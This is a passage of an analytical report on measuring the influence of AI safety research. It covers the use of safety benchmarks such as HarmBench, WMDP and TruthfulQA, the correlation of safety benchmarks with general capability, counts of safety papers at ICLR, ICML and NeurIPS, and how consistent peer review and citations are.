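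The highest level is also the hardest to measure by sampling. Suppose 1,000 papers cite a benchmark and an analyst reads 200 of them at random. If 70 ran it, 16 reported it as a main result and three used it to choose a method, the best estimates for all 1,000 are 350, 80 and 15. The last figure is very uncertain, since three cases in 200 are consistent with about 3 to 43 papers in the full set. Searching the full texts for the benchmark's name near words such as "selected" or "tuned", then reading the matches, would be more efficient. The analyst would still miss researchers who looked at a score while developing a method and never mentioned it.

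### HarmBench, WMDP and TruthfulQA

HarmBench (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks. It covers 410 behaviours that break laws or norms. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used it to test models against three kinds of jailbreak. Several of the *Safetywashing* researchers, including Mazeika, had helped create HarmBench, so this was not outside use.

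Other groups were running HarmBench in 2026. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used it in a study of 56 benchmarks and 53 models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected responses to eight safety benchmarks, including HarmBench, from up to 192 models. Both papers studied the benchmarks themselves, so they show that HarmBench is well known, but not that it has guided anyone's safety methods.

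A model can get a perfect HarmBench score by refusing every request. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. Fonseca Rivera's team put the correlation at around −0.7, and Desai's team found a similar but weaker pattern (−0.42) across larger groups of refusal and over-refusal benchmarks. If a paper reports a better HarmBench score but no test of over-refusal, its method may only have made the model refuse more often.

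WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, also dates from 2024. Its multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so a safer model gets more of them wrong. The benchmark is also intended to help researchers develop unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a trained model. An unlearning paper that uses WMDP scores to choose its method's settings would be at the highest level of uptake.

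A low WMDP score can mean either that a model lacks the knowledge or that it refuses to share it. Desai's team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sample of 1,000 questions and marked refusals as wrong. The model refused 666, so it could have scored at most 33.4%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. That score might fairly describe what an ordinary user can get from the model, but it would badly understate what someone with a working jailbreak could get. The difference matters when comparing a model that refuses with one that has unlearned the knowledge.

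Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA in 2022, with 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from models. HELM included it from the start, which gave it a large audience outside the safety community, but classed it as a test of knowledge. Researchers often use it in experiments on truthfulness and deception, and both 2026 teams also ran it.

All three benchmarks can still tell models apart. Desai's team called a benchmark saturated if

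$$\frac{\text{top score} - \text{median score}}{\text{possible range}} < 0.05,$$

because the best models then do hardly better than a typical one. RealToxicityPrompts and SALAD-Bench, two other safety benchmarks, failed this test, while HarmBench, WMDP and TruthfulQA passed. But half of the 53 models came out before October 2024, and some were tiny. Weak models pull the median down, so a benchmark could pass and still be useless for comparing the newest models.

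Companies seem to report results on these benchmarks less often than researchers run them. For ten major model releases from August 2025 to March 2026, Desai's team listed which of the team's 56 benchmarks the developers reported. No developer reported results on HarmBench or TruthfulQA, and only xAI reported results on WMDP, for Grok 4.1.

### The *Safetywashing* study

A model's TruthfulQA score may rise simply because the model has more general knowledge. Ren and colleagues tested how common this problem is among safety benchmarks. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in general capability as progress on safety.

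They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge), and put them in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they found the weighted combination of columns along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. Model i's capability score is

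$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} B_{ij}\, w_j,$$

where w is the weight of benchmark j. This one number captured about 71% of the variation between the models. It ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B among the examples they published.

The next step was to rank the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, after reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

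$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. If five models rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th in capability and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th in safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. Ren's team considered a correlation below 0.4 low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

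| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for experiments on scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
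| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. WMDP's correlation is at least as strong as TruthfulQA's, but in the opposite direction, because more capable models know more about dangerous subjects. Training a larger model is therefore not enough to improve a WMDP score, which makes the benchmark hard to use for safetywashing.

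Sometimes the scoring rule matters more than the subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, for which lower is better. Ren's team found a correlation of 0.955 between accuracy on MMLU and calibration by the Brier score, but only 0.201 when they used a different measure, the root mean squared calibration error. The reason is that the Brier score has two parts:

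$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p_c - c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

In this formula, c is the model's confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. A model that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. The first part of the formula is zero for both, but their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.24. Someone who compared only the Brier scores would wrongly conclude that the first model was better calibrated.

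If 500 papers report TruthfulQA scores and the scores rise every year, the papers are evidence that people use the benchmark. The rising scores are only weak evidence that it led anyone to make models more truthful, because larger models would have raised them anyway. An analyst can partly separate the effect of new methods from the effect of larger models by checking what each paper compares. If a paper tests a model with and without a new method, any improvement probably comes from the method. A comparison between an old model and a larger new one can't show that. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers easily stop holding the model constant, and recommend reporting each new benchmark's correlation with capability.

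### Objections and later tests

nostalgebraist, who proposed the logit lens, questioned the statistics in a comment on adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the forum post about the study. One diagram treats a benchmark as suitable for safetywashing if it has both a high correlation and a high "slope", but the methods section never defines slope. If it means the slope of an ordinary regression line, the two are related:

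$$\text{slope} = r\,\frac{s_y}{s_x}$$

Here r is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and the s's are the standard deviations of the safety scores (y) and capability scores (x). Suppose two benchmarks both correlate at 0.9 with capability, but models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points on the first and 1 point on the second. A model one standard deviation more capable would be expected to score 13.5 points higher on the first and 0.9 points higher on the second. A safety method that adds five points would be easy to mistake for greater capability on the first benchmark, but not on the second. One of the study's authors agreed that the spread of scores was a more natural way to make the point. Rank correlations ignore that spread, so the table above can't show which benchmarks are like the second one.

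The companies with the most capable models may also put the most work into safety training, which would make both scores rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. This can't fully explain the TruthfulQA result, because the correlation was still 0.70 among base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into chatbots.

The small number of models is a more serious limitation. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation beyond about ±0.39 roughly 5% of the time, so the figures for BBQ and HarmBench are consistent with no relationship. Correlations from small samples can also be unstable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two benchmarks for AI agents with seven models, but 0.02 with 18.

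Wang's team also confirmed that the scoring rule matters. R-Judge asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and say whether each was unsafe. The correlation with MMLU was 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe. R-Judge's official score is F1, and 52.7% of its records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so

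$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} \approx 0.69,$$

which beat five of the 21 real models.

Desai and colleagues carried out the broadest later test, which partly supports the original study. Benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other safety benchmarks, but the average difference was only 0.04. They also found that safety benchmarks on the same topic often ranked models quite differently, so two papers that both report progress on "refusal" can be measuring rather different things. Shared use of a language model as the judge predicted the similarity of two benchmarks better than a shared topic did.

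Some newer benchmarks include the kind of check that Ren's team recommended. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which covers ten models in ten languages, found that higher MMLU accuracy went with fewer successful attacks (−0.47). The relationship almost vanished (−0.03) after the researchers removed each model's and each language's average, but that adjustment also removes the differences between models that Ren's team studied, so the result doesn't contradict their findings. These checks may reflect the influence of *Safetywashing* on how people build benchmarks, but benchmark designers had other reasons to include them.

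### Popular benchmarks with known flaws

BBQ, a test of social bias, is an example of a benchmark that people use despite its problems. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai's team found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Yet developers reported BBQ results for three of the ten releases, and for two of those it was the only bias benchmark they reported.

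BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes questions with a clear answer only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Ren et al. noted that Google DeepMind reported results on the clear questions as a safety measure, although accuracy on them had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

One popular benchmark with flaws doesn't prove that popular benchmarks are worse than others. Wang and colleagues mention reviews of 445 language model benchmarks and 210 safety benchmarks, both of which found recurring problems with what the tests measure. To learn whether researchers prefer better benchmarks, someone would have to rate each benchmark's quality without knowing its popularity, then compare the ratings with the number of papers that ran it. Counting known flaws wouldn't work, because more people look for flaws in popular benchmarks.

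### The MMLU trap

MMLU asks multiple-choice questions on a wide range of subjects to test what a model learned from its training text. Its first author is Dan Hendrycks, whose papers were central to the dispute over AugMix, and Jacob Steinhardt is a co-author. Judged by its influence on the field, MMLU is very successful. Developers reported it or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, for eight of the ten releases that Desai's team examined.

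A citation of MMLU is almost no evidence of the influence of safety research, because most people who run MMLU want to know how capable a model is. Hendrycks himself helped make MMLU part of the capability score in *Safetywashing*, and safety benchmarks ought to measure something distinct from that score. Even safety researchers may cite MMLU only because they needed a capability test, as Wang's team did.

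Adding up citations by author or organisation can mistake interest in a safety researcher's other work for interest in safety. Hendrycks was first author of both MMLU and ETHICS, which came out at the same conference in the same year. ETHICS, unlike MMLU, tries to measure something about safety, but none of the ten releases included ETHICS results. If an analyst combined the two papers' citations under "work by safety researchers", the popularity of MMLU would look like interest in machine ethics. Selecting each paper for the corpus by its subject, regardless of who wrote it, avoids this error.

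Classifying benchmarks by their intended purpose doesn't solve the problem either. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions intended to help researchers study scalable oversight, so such a rule might well include it. But its correlation with capability was 0.78, and Wang's team used it alongside MMLU to measure knowledge. To count GPQA's influence on safety research, an analyst would have to find the papers that use it to study how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do.

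### The loss of Papers with Code

Some of this counting used to be much easier with Papers with Code, a public website that linked papers to their code and kept leaderboards of benchmark results. Codesota's *The Papers with Code API, and what replaced it* (2026) explains that programs could request results from the site by paper, dataset, metric and value. An analyst could have used those records to list papers that reported a TruthfulQA score, without opening thousands of PDFs.

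Meta closed Papers with Code, which it owned, without notice on 24 and 25 July 2025, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026). The site's address now leads to a page of trending papers on Hugging Face, and the leaderboards are gone. Codesota wants to be the site's successor, so it has an interest in stressing what was lost. Coursera also dates the closure to July 2025 but points out that the old data is still publicly available. It repeats an earlier estimate by one of the site's creators of more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards.

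The surviving data is useful, with some caution, for studying adoption up to mid-2025. Leaderboards are meant to show the best scores, so they probably left out many papers that ran a safety benchmark only as a side check. The records also end when the site did, so a chart based on them would show the use of every benchmark collapsing in 2025, even if researchers were still using them.

An engineer at Hugging Face, writing as nielz_r, has begun to rebuild the site. He explains in *Reviving Papers with Code* that AI agents read the papers and create the leaderboards, and that he checks the results himself. So far he has included only high-impact papers he knows have leading results. That is a sensible way to start a leaderboard, but it would misrepresent adoption, because a little-known group that used HarmBench to choose its training method wouldn't appear.

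For now, anyone who wants to count recent uses of a safety benchmark has to extract them from the papers. A language model could search the full texts for results tables that name the benchmark and record which models were tested. Someone would still have to check a sample by hand, especially to see whether the scores came from new tests or were copied.

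## Acceptance at major machine learning conferences

Conference acceptance is easier to count than the use of a benchmark, because ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS publish lists of the papers they accept. In 2026 a team used the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash to classify every paper the three conferences had accepted since 2019. The model sorted the 55,794 papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

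| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The three conferences have similar shares, so the missing NeurIPS papers should affect the 2026 total much more than the percentage.

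The share grew about 25-fold, but that figure depends heavily on the count of nine papers in 2019. If the model missed another nine that year, the growth was about 12-fold. The rise from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026 is more reliable because it is based on far more papers.

The team published its rubric and the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can check a decision, but its write-up gives no error rate. The model classed only 0.33% of 2019 papers as safety research, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than that in 2019. It may make more mistakes on recent papers, because many more of them are about language models and fall close to the boundary. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the non-safety papers in 2026, about 110 of the 999 papers it flagged wouldn't be safety research.

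The tracker contains only accepted papers, so it can't show directly whether researchers submitted more safety papers or reviewers became keener on them. The two are related by

$$\text{share of accepted papers} = \text{share of submissions} \times \frac{a_{\text{safety}}}{a_{\text{all}}},$$

where the a's are acceptance rates. The overall rate stayed between 20% and 30%. At 25%, the fraction can't exceed 4, even if reviewers accept every safety paper. If reviewers treated safety papers like any others in 2019, their enthusiasm could explain at most a fourfold rise. The share of submissions about safety must then have grown at least sixfold.

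### Topics that hardly appear

The team also had the model assign each safety paper to one of 17 topics.

| Topic | Papers | Topic | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
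| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Biological risk | 3 |
| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its faults. Control research aims to stop a model from causing harm even if it is trying to. Model organisms are models that researchers train to have a dangerous trait so that they can study that trait.

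Some of the counts are low because each paper is assigned only one topic. If a team trains a model to deceive people and then looks for signs of deception in its internal numbers, their paper could go under model organisms, scheming or interpretability, but it counts toward only one. More than five of the 2,328 papers probably use model organisms.

Some of the rest is probably missing because the topics are new. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, interpretability overtook it in 2023, and work on scheming, monitoring and dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing. Some researchers may also never have submitted their work. Many alignment researchers release results as forum posts, and people who study biological risk may have security reasons to keep details private. Others may have published at language processing or security conferences, which the tracker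 doesn't cover.

Reviewers may also have rejected papers on these topics, which one could check because ICLR makes its rejected submissions public. Suppose that ICLR accepted five control papers in a year when it accepted 28.5% of all submissions. At that rate, there would have been about 18 control submissions. If a search found 60, rejection would explain much of the topic's absence. If it found 15, most control researchers must be publishing elsewhere.

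Research can also influence conference papers without appearing in the proceedings. The logit lens first appeared in a forum post, so the tracker can't include it, but papers that use it would count under interpretability.

### Influence or relabelling

Researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations now write most of the safety papers. The team searched the first page and acknowledgements of each paper for a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders, then had a language model check every match. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers the team could retrieve had one, or 16%. The team couldn't retrieve another 45 papers from 2026 because their titles had changed. The number of papers without a link rose from four to 804.

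The team estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. A more serious problem is that the search covers only a paper's own affiliations and acknowledgements, so a former MATS fellow who now works at a university and has no safety funding counts as an outsider.

Across all years, about 600 papers had a link. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, appears in the acknowledgements of 120, and the next funder on the list appears in ten. The ranking of organisations depends on how papers are credited. MATS comes first with 48 papers if each paper is credited only to the organisation that led it. If each paper is credited to every affiliated organisation, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

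Some of the outside researchers behind these 804 papers may have given a new name to work they would have done anyway, so the papers may be weaker evidence than they seem that safety research has influenced the wider field. These researchers have a reason to relabel their work, because fashionable topics seem to do better in review. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, found that ten fast-growing topics at ICLR 2026 had an average acceptance rate of 32.5%, compared with 24.6% for ten established topics that were shrinking or growing slowly, even though the two groups had almost the same median scores.

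A change of name can't easily explain the whole increase. If safety research had also made up 8.3% of accepted papers in 2019, there would have been about 225 safety papers that year. The language model identified nine, and it classified each paper by its abstract, so a paper could count as safety research without using the word "safety".

The tracker's definition of safety research may have had a larger effect. Toner and Acharya's map of older research includes thousands of papers on adversarial examples, yet the tracker has only nine safety papers of any kind from 2019, so it must have put most of that year's work on adversarial examples in another class. If it counts attacks on chatbots as safety research but not attacks on image classifiers, a researcher who switched from image classifiers to chatbots would add to the safety total without changing interests much.

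Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards together make up 34% of the tracker's safety papers. Even if all of these continued older security research, two thirds would remain, though some of those have other explanations. For example, alignment training includes ways of making chatbots follow instructions, which companies want for commercial reasons. The safety share also grew most, proportionally, between 2023 and 2024, when researchers were publishing work they had begun after ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT gave many people a reason to study misbehaving language models, whether or not they had read any safety research.

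A researcher could learn more by taking a random sample of the 804 papers, comparing each with its authors' earlier publications, and looking for citations that credit safety research as the source of the problem or method. Influence is likely if an author changed topic and credits a safety paper, but unlikely if the author has worked on attacks since 2017 and cites safety research only in the first paragraph.

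### How the definition changes the share

Roytburg and Miller classified 2,874 of 102,329 conference papers (2.8%) as purely about safety. The tracker's share is higher, at 4.2%, mostly because of the years covered rather than a looser definition of safety. Roytburg and Miller's data stop before ICML and NeurIPS 2025, while more than half of the tracker's safety papers come from 2025 and 2026.

| Count | Papers | Share |
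|---|---|---|
| Tracker, all years | 2,328 of 55,794 | 4.2% |
| Tracker, 2020–2024 only | 576 of 28,865 | 2.0% |
| Roytburg and Miller, purely safety, twelve conferences | 2,874 of 102,329 | 2.8% |
| Roytburg and Miller, safety or ethics, only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2,046 of 33,985 | 6.0% |

The tracker's share is lower than Roytburg and Miller's over roughly the same years. One reason may be that their safety keywords include "explainability", "formal verification" and "distributional shift", while the tracker probably puts many papers on these subjects in a separate class for reliability and explainability. The conferences also differ, since Roytburg and Miller included language processing and ethics conferences.

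On papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, their keywords caught 90.7% of safety papers but also wrongly flagged 41.3% of the other papers. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check the keyword matches. Its decisions matched those of two human annotators in 109 and 113 of 120 cases, and the annotators agreed with each other in 111. Roytburg and Miller report this last figure as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but 0.925 is 111 divided by 120, without the correction for chance agreement that Cohen's kappa requires.

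The filters also gave different results at different conferences. At NeurIPS, the keywords flagged 12.8% of papers, and the language model discarded nearly half of those. At ICLR, the keywords flagged 5.8%, and the model discarded only 11 of 613. The two conferences cover much the same subjects, so the difference may come from the data or the processing.

Anyone who quotes the share of conference papers that are about AI safety should also give the definition of safety used, the conferences and the years. Growth within one dataset is more reliable than a comparison between two, provided that the classifier labels old and new papers by the same standard.

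### What acceptance shows about one paper

NeurIPS has twice tested how consistent its decisions are. In 2014, the organisers gave 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale, duplicating a random 10% of submissions without telling the reviewers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). In both years, the conference normally accepted a paper if either committee did.

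| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The random figure comes from the acceptance rate p. Two committees that each accept papers at random disagree with probability

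$$2p(1-p),$$

which is 35.1% for the 2021 rate of 22.7%. The real committees did better than that, though about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated its reviewing.

Acceptance still gives some information about a paper. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee rejected or whose authors withdrew it after seeing the reviews. Many disagreements also concerned borderline papers. When the organisers asked the people who had managed the conflicting reviews, 48% of the answers were that the paper could have been either accepted or rejected, 45% that their own committee was right, and 7% that the other committee was right.

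Luck has a much smaller effect on large totals, relative to their size. Suppose that each submission has an independent 25% chance of acceptance. The expected number of acceptances from 4,000 safety submissions is then 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 27. A small organisation with eight submissions would expect two acceptances, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and could easily have none one year and four the next. Acceptance is therefore a much better measure for a field than for a paper or a small group.

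Systematic differences between topics don't average out, however. Xu and colleagues studied 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR from 2021 to 2026. Among papers with an average score of about 5 out of 10, the five most successful topics had an acceptance rate of 52.6% and the five least successful had 6.6%. Comparing extremes exaggerates the problem, since the typical difference between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points in 2026. The gaps don't prove unfairness, because area chairs, who recommend the decisions, may have had good reasons that the scores don't capture.

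Xu and colleagues give no figure for safety as a whole. If safety papers had the same 32.5% acceptance rate as the ten fast-growing topics, and the average rate were ICLR's 28.5%, the tracker's 8.3% share of accepted papers in 2026 would correspond to 7.3% of submissions. A preference for fashionable topics at that level would inflate the tracker's share by about one percentage point, which is small compared with the growth since 2019.

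### Reviewer scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared papers' review scores with their citations on Semantic Scholar. They used the logarithm of one plus the citation count so that a few highly cited papers wouldn't dominate the result.

| Score | Papers | Correlation with later citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
| Predicted impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 |
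| Reviewer's confidence | 414 accepted | 0.25 |
| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 |

Among accepted papers, the quality score had no detectable relationship with citations. Reviewers' confidence in their reviews predicted citations better, perhaps because reviewers were more confident about clearly written papers, which are also easier to cite. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

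That conclusion may be a little harsh. Accepted papers nearly all have high scores, and a correlation usually gets weaker when one variable has a narrow range. If the conference had accepted papers at random, the accepted papers' scores might have predicted citations better. The figure for rejected papers is also uncertain, because Cortes and Lawrence could find only 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers. Still, a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in citations, and the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

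Many rejected papers are later published elsewhere. Of the 680 papers, 427 later appeared at other venues, including 72 at AAAI, another large AI conference, and 33 at ICML. The tracker may therefore include a safety paper that NeurIPS rejected if it appears at ICML a year later, but miss it if it appears at AAAI.

None of this shows whether acceptance itself increases a paper's citations. The 2021 experiment offers a way to test this because the organisers gave randomly chosen papers two chances of acceptance. About 34% of these duplicated papers were accepted, compared with 26% of the others. If acceptance increases citations, the duplicated papers should have more citations on average, counting both accepted and rejected ones. The acceptance rates differ by only eight percentage points, so the comparison would probably detect only a large effect.

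### Reviewing at current submission volumes

According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026), submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 21,575 four years later, and then to 30,709 in 2026. ICML received 26,600 in 2026, according to *Rejoinder* (2026), part of a debate among statisticians about peer review. Qualified reviewers are scarce. By ICLR's count, about a fifth of its 2026 submissions had no author who was also reviewing for the conference.

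NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between its two experiments without any clear change in disagreement, so more submissions don't necessarily make decisions less consistent. But the conference has more than tripled in size since the 2021 experiment and hasn't published a third, so nobody knows whether the 2021 figures still hold.

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviewing with about three reviewers per paper and set the amount of disagreement to match the 2014 and 2021 experiments. In their model, a paper that ranks in the top 3 to 10% of submissions has a 74% chance of acceptance, and about one accepted paper in ten comes from the bottom half. Because the amount of disagreement is an input to the model, the results can't show whether reviewing has become worse.

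In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured features of reviews such as length, the number of requests to the authors, and how often reviewers referred to specific parts of the paper. They found no consistent fall in the quality of the typical review at ICLR, NeurIPS or a shared reviewing system for language processing conferences. This is some reassurance, but a detailed review can still be wrong, and language models can easily write long, specific comments. ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to use language models, while NeurIPS 2025 prohibited them for the main reviewing tasks (*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, 2026).

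New limits on submissions could affect future counts of safety papers. For 2027, ICLR will limit authors who have never published at a major venue to one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, this rule blocked 3.6% of papers, and authors who had entered in the latest cycle led 76% of those. Safety research has many newcomers, including fellows and independent researchers, so its share of papers could fall even without a drop in interest.

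### Workshops, talks and awards

A workshop paper is weaker evidence of outside approval than a main conference paper, partly because a workshop's reviewers often already work on the topic. A workshop such as the one on machine learning safety at NeurIPS in 2022 does show that the conference's organisers expected enough people to attend. Informal meet-ups are even weaker evidence of outside approval. The organisers of one meet-up for safety researchers report, on a page published by ICLR, that similar events at the three conferences in 2023 and 2024 drew 150 to 300 people. That suggests a sizeable community, but most of those people may already have worked on safety.

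NeurIPS also selects some accepted papers for talks (orals) or extra prominence (spotlights). In 2021 it chose 55 orals and 260 spotlights from 2,334 accepted papers. These choices are even less repeatable than acceptance. Among the 882 duplicated papers, one committee chose 29 for an oral or spotlight and the other chose 25, with only three in common. One committee rejected 26 papers that the other picked as spotlights. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that the people choosing consider factors other than scores, such as whether a paper will interest a broad audience. A spotlight for a safety paper may therefore show that a few senior researchers thought it would interest others, but it is poor evidence that the paper is better than one presented only as a poster.

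Small committees choose the winners of best-paper awards soon after submission, before anyone knows whether other researchers will use the work. Neither NeurIPS experiment tested these awards, but the results for spotlights suggest that another committee might often choose different papers. Safety-related papers have received similar honours. Nina Panickssery's paper on steering Llama 2 won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, which is separate from the conference's best-paper awards, and the paper that introduced DPO was a runner-up at NeurIPS 2023. DPO's award is hard to count as recognition for safety research, since a simpler way to train chatbots on human preferences is useful to people with no interest in safety.

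Test-of-time awards are better evidence of influence than acceptance is, because committees give them to papers from about ten years earlier and can see what effect they had. *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which drew attention to adversarial examples, was the runner-up for ICLR's award in 2024. This counts as a success for safety research only if the inclusion rule covers the paper.

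Because of the long wait, very few safety papers have been eligible so far. The 2017 RLHF paper by Christiano and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS, so under a ten-year rule it could win in 2027. The tracker's nine safety papers from 2019 won't be eligible until 2029. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* will probably never be eligible, because it doesn't seem to have appeared at a conference.

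## Whether popular safety research is important research

A safety paper can greatly influence machine learning without making AI much safer. Citations, later use and conference acceptance are useful for judging importance only if the papers that score well on them are also the ones that informed people consider important.

Nobody can check the indicators against safety itself the way medical researchers check treatments against death rates, because much of the research concerns disasters that haven't happened. Companies also apply many methods to a model at once and replace the model within months, so it is hard to tell which paper deserves credit when a model behaves well. Expert opinion is the best available substitute, but experts know which papers are famous, and this affects their judgment.

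### Citations and expert ratings in other fields

The largest comparison of citations with expert opinion uses scores from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a UK assessment used to allocate about £2 billion of research funding a year. In 2021, over 1,000 experts scored universities' research for originality, significance and rigour, from one star (nationally recognised) to four (world-leading). *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compared the provisional scores of 87,739 journal articles with their citations.

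They used a normalised citation count, with each article's citations c on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\ln(1+c)}{\text{average of } \ln(1+c) \text{ for the same field and year}}$$

If the field's average is 2.3, an article with 99 citations scores 2 and one with 9,999 scores 4.

Citations correlated positively with expert scores in all 34 fields, but the correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.57. It was highest in medicine and the natural sciences and lowest in the arts and humanities, with engineering usually in between. No field's 25 most cited articles all got four stars, though seven fields came close.

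To see what such correlations mean for a single article, suppose that citations (on the logarithmic scale) and quality both follow bell curves. An article whose citations are two standard deviations above average then has a probability of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

of being better than average, where r is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 92% for a correlation of 0.57, 74% for 0.3 and 52% for 0.02.

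Finding the very best articles is harder. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2022) uses results from the previous REF to check how well citation thresholds identified four-star articles from 2008. The thresholds classified 76.4% of articles correctly, slightly less than the 76.6% that would have been correct if every article had been classified as below four stars. This test pooled all fields, so citations might have done better in some of them.

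Citations agree more closely with expert scores for whole universities than for individual papers. In computer science, the correlation between a university's share of four-star research and its share of very highly cited articles was about 0.7 to 0.75. As with conference acceptance, averaging over many papers reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't reduce an advantage that all papers on a topic share, such as a large audience. These figures therefore don't show that citations can rank safety topics.

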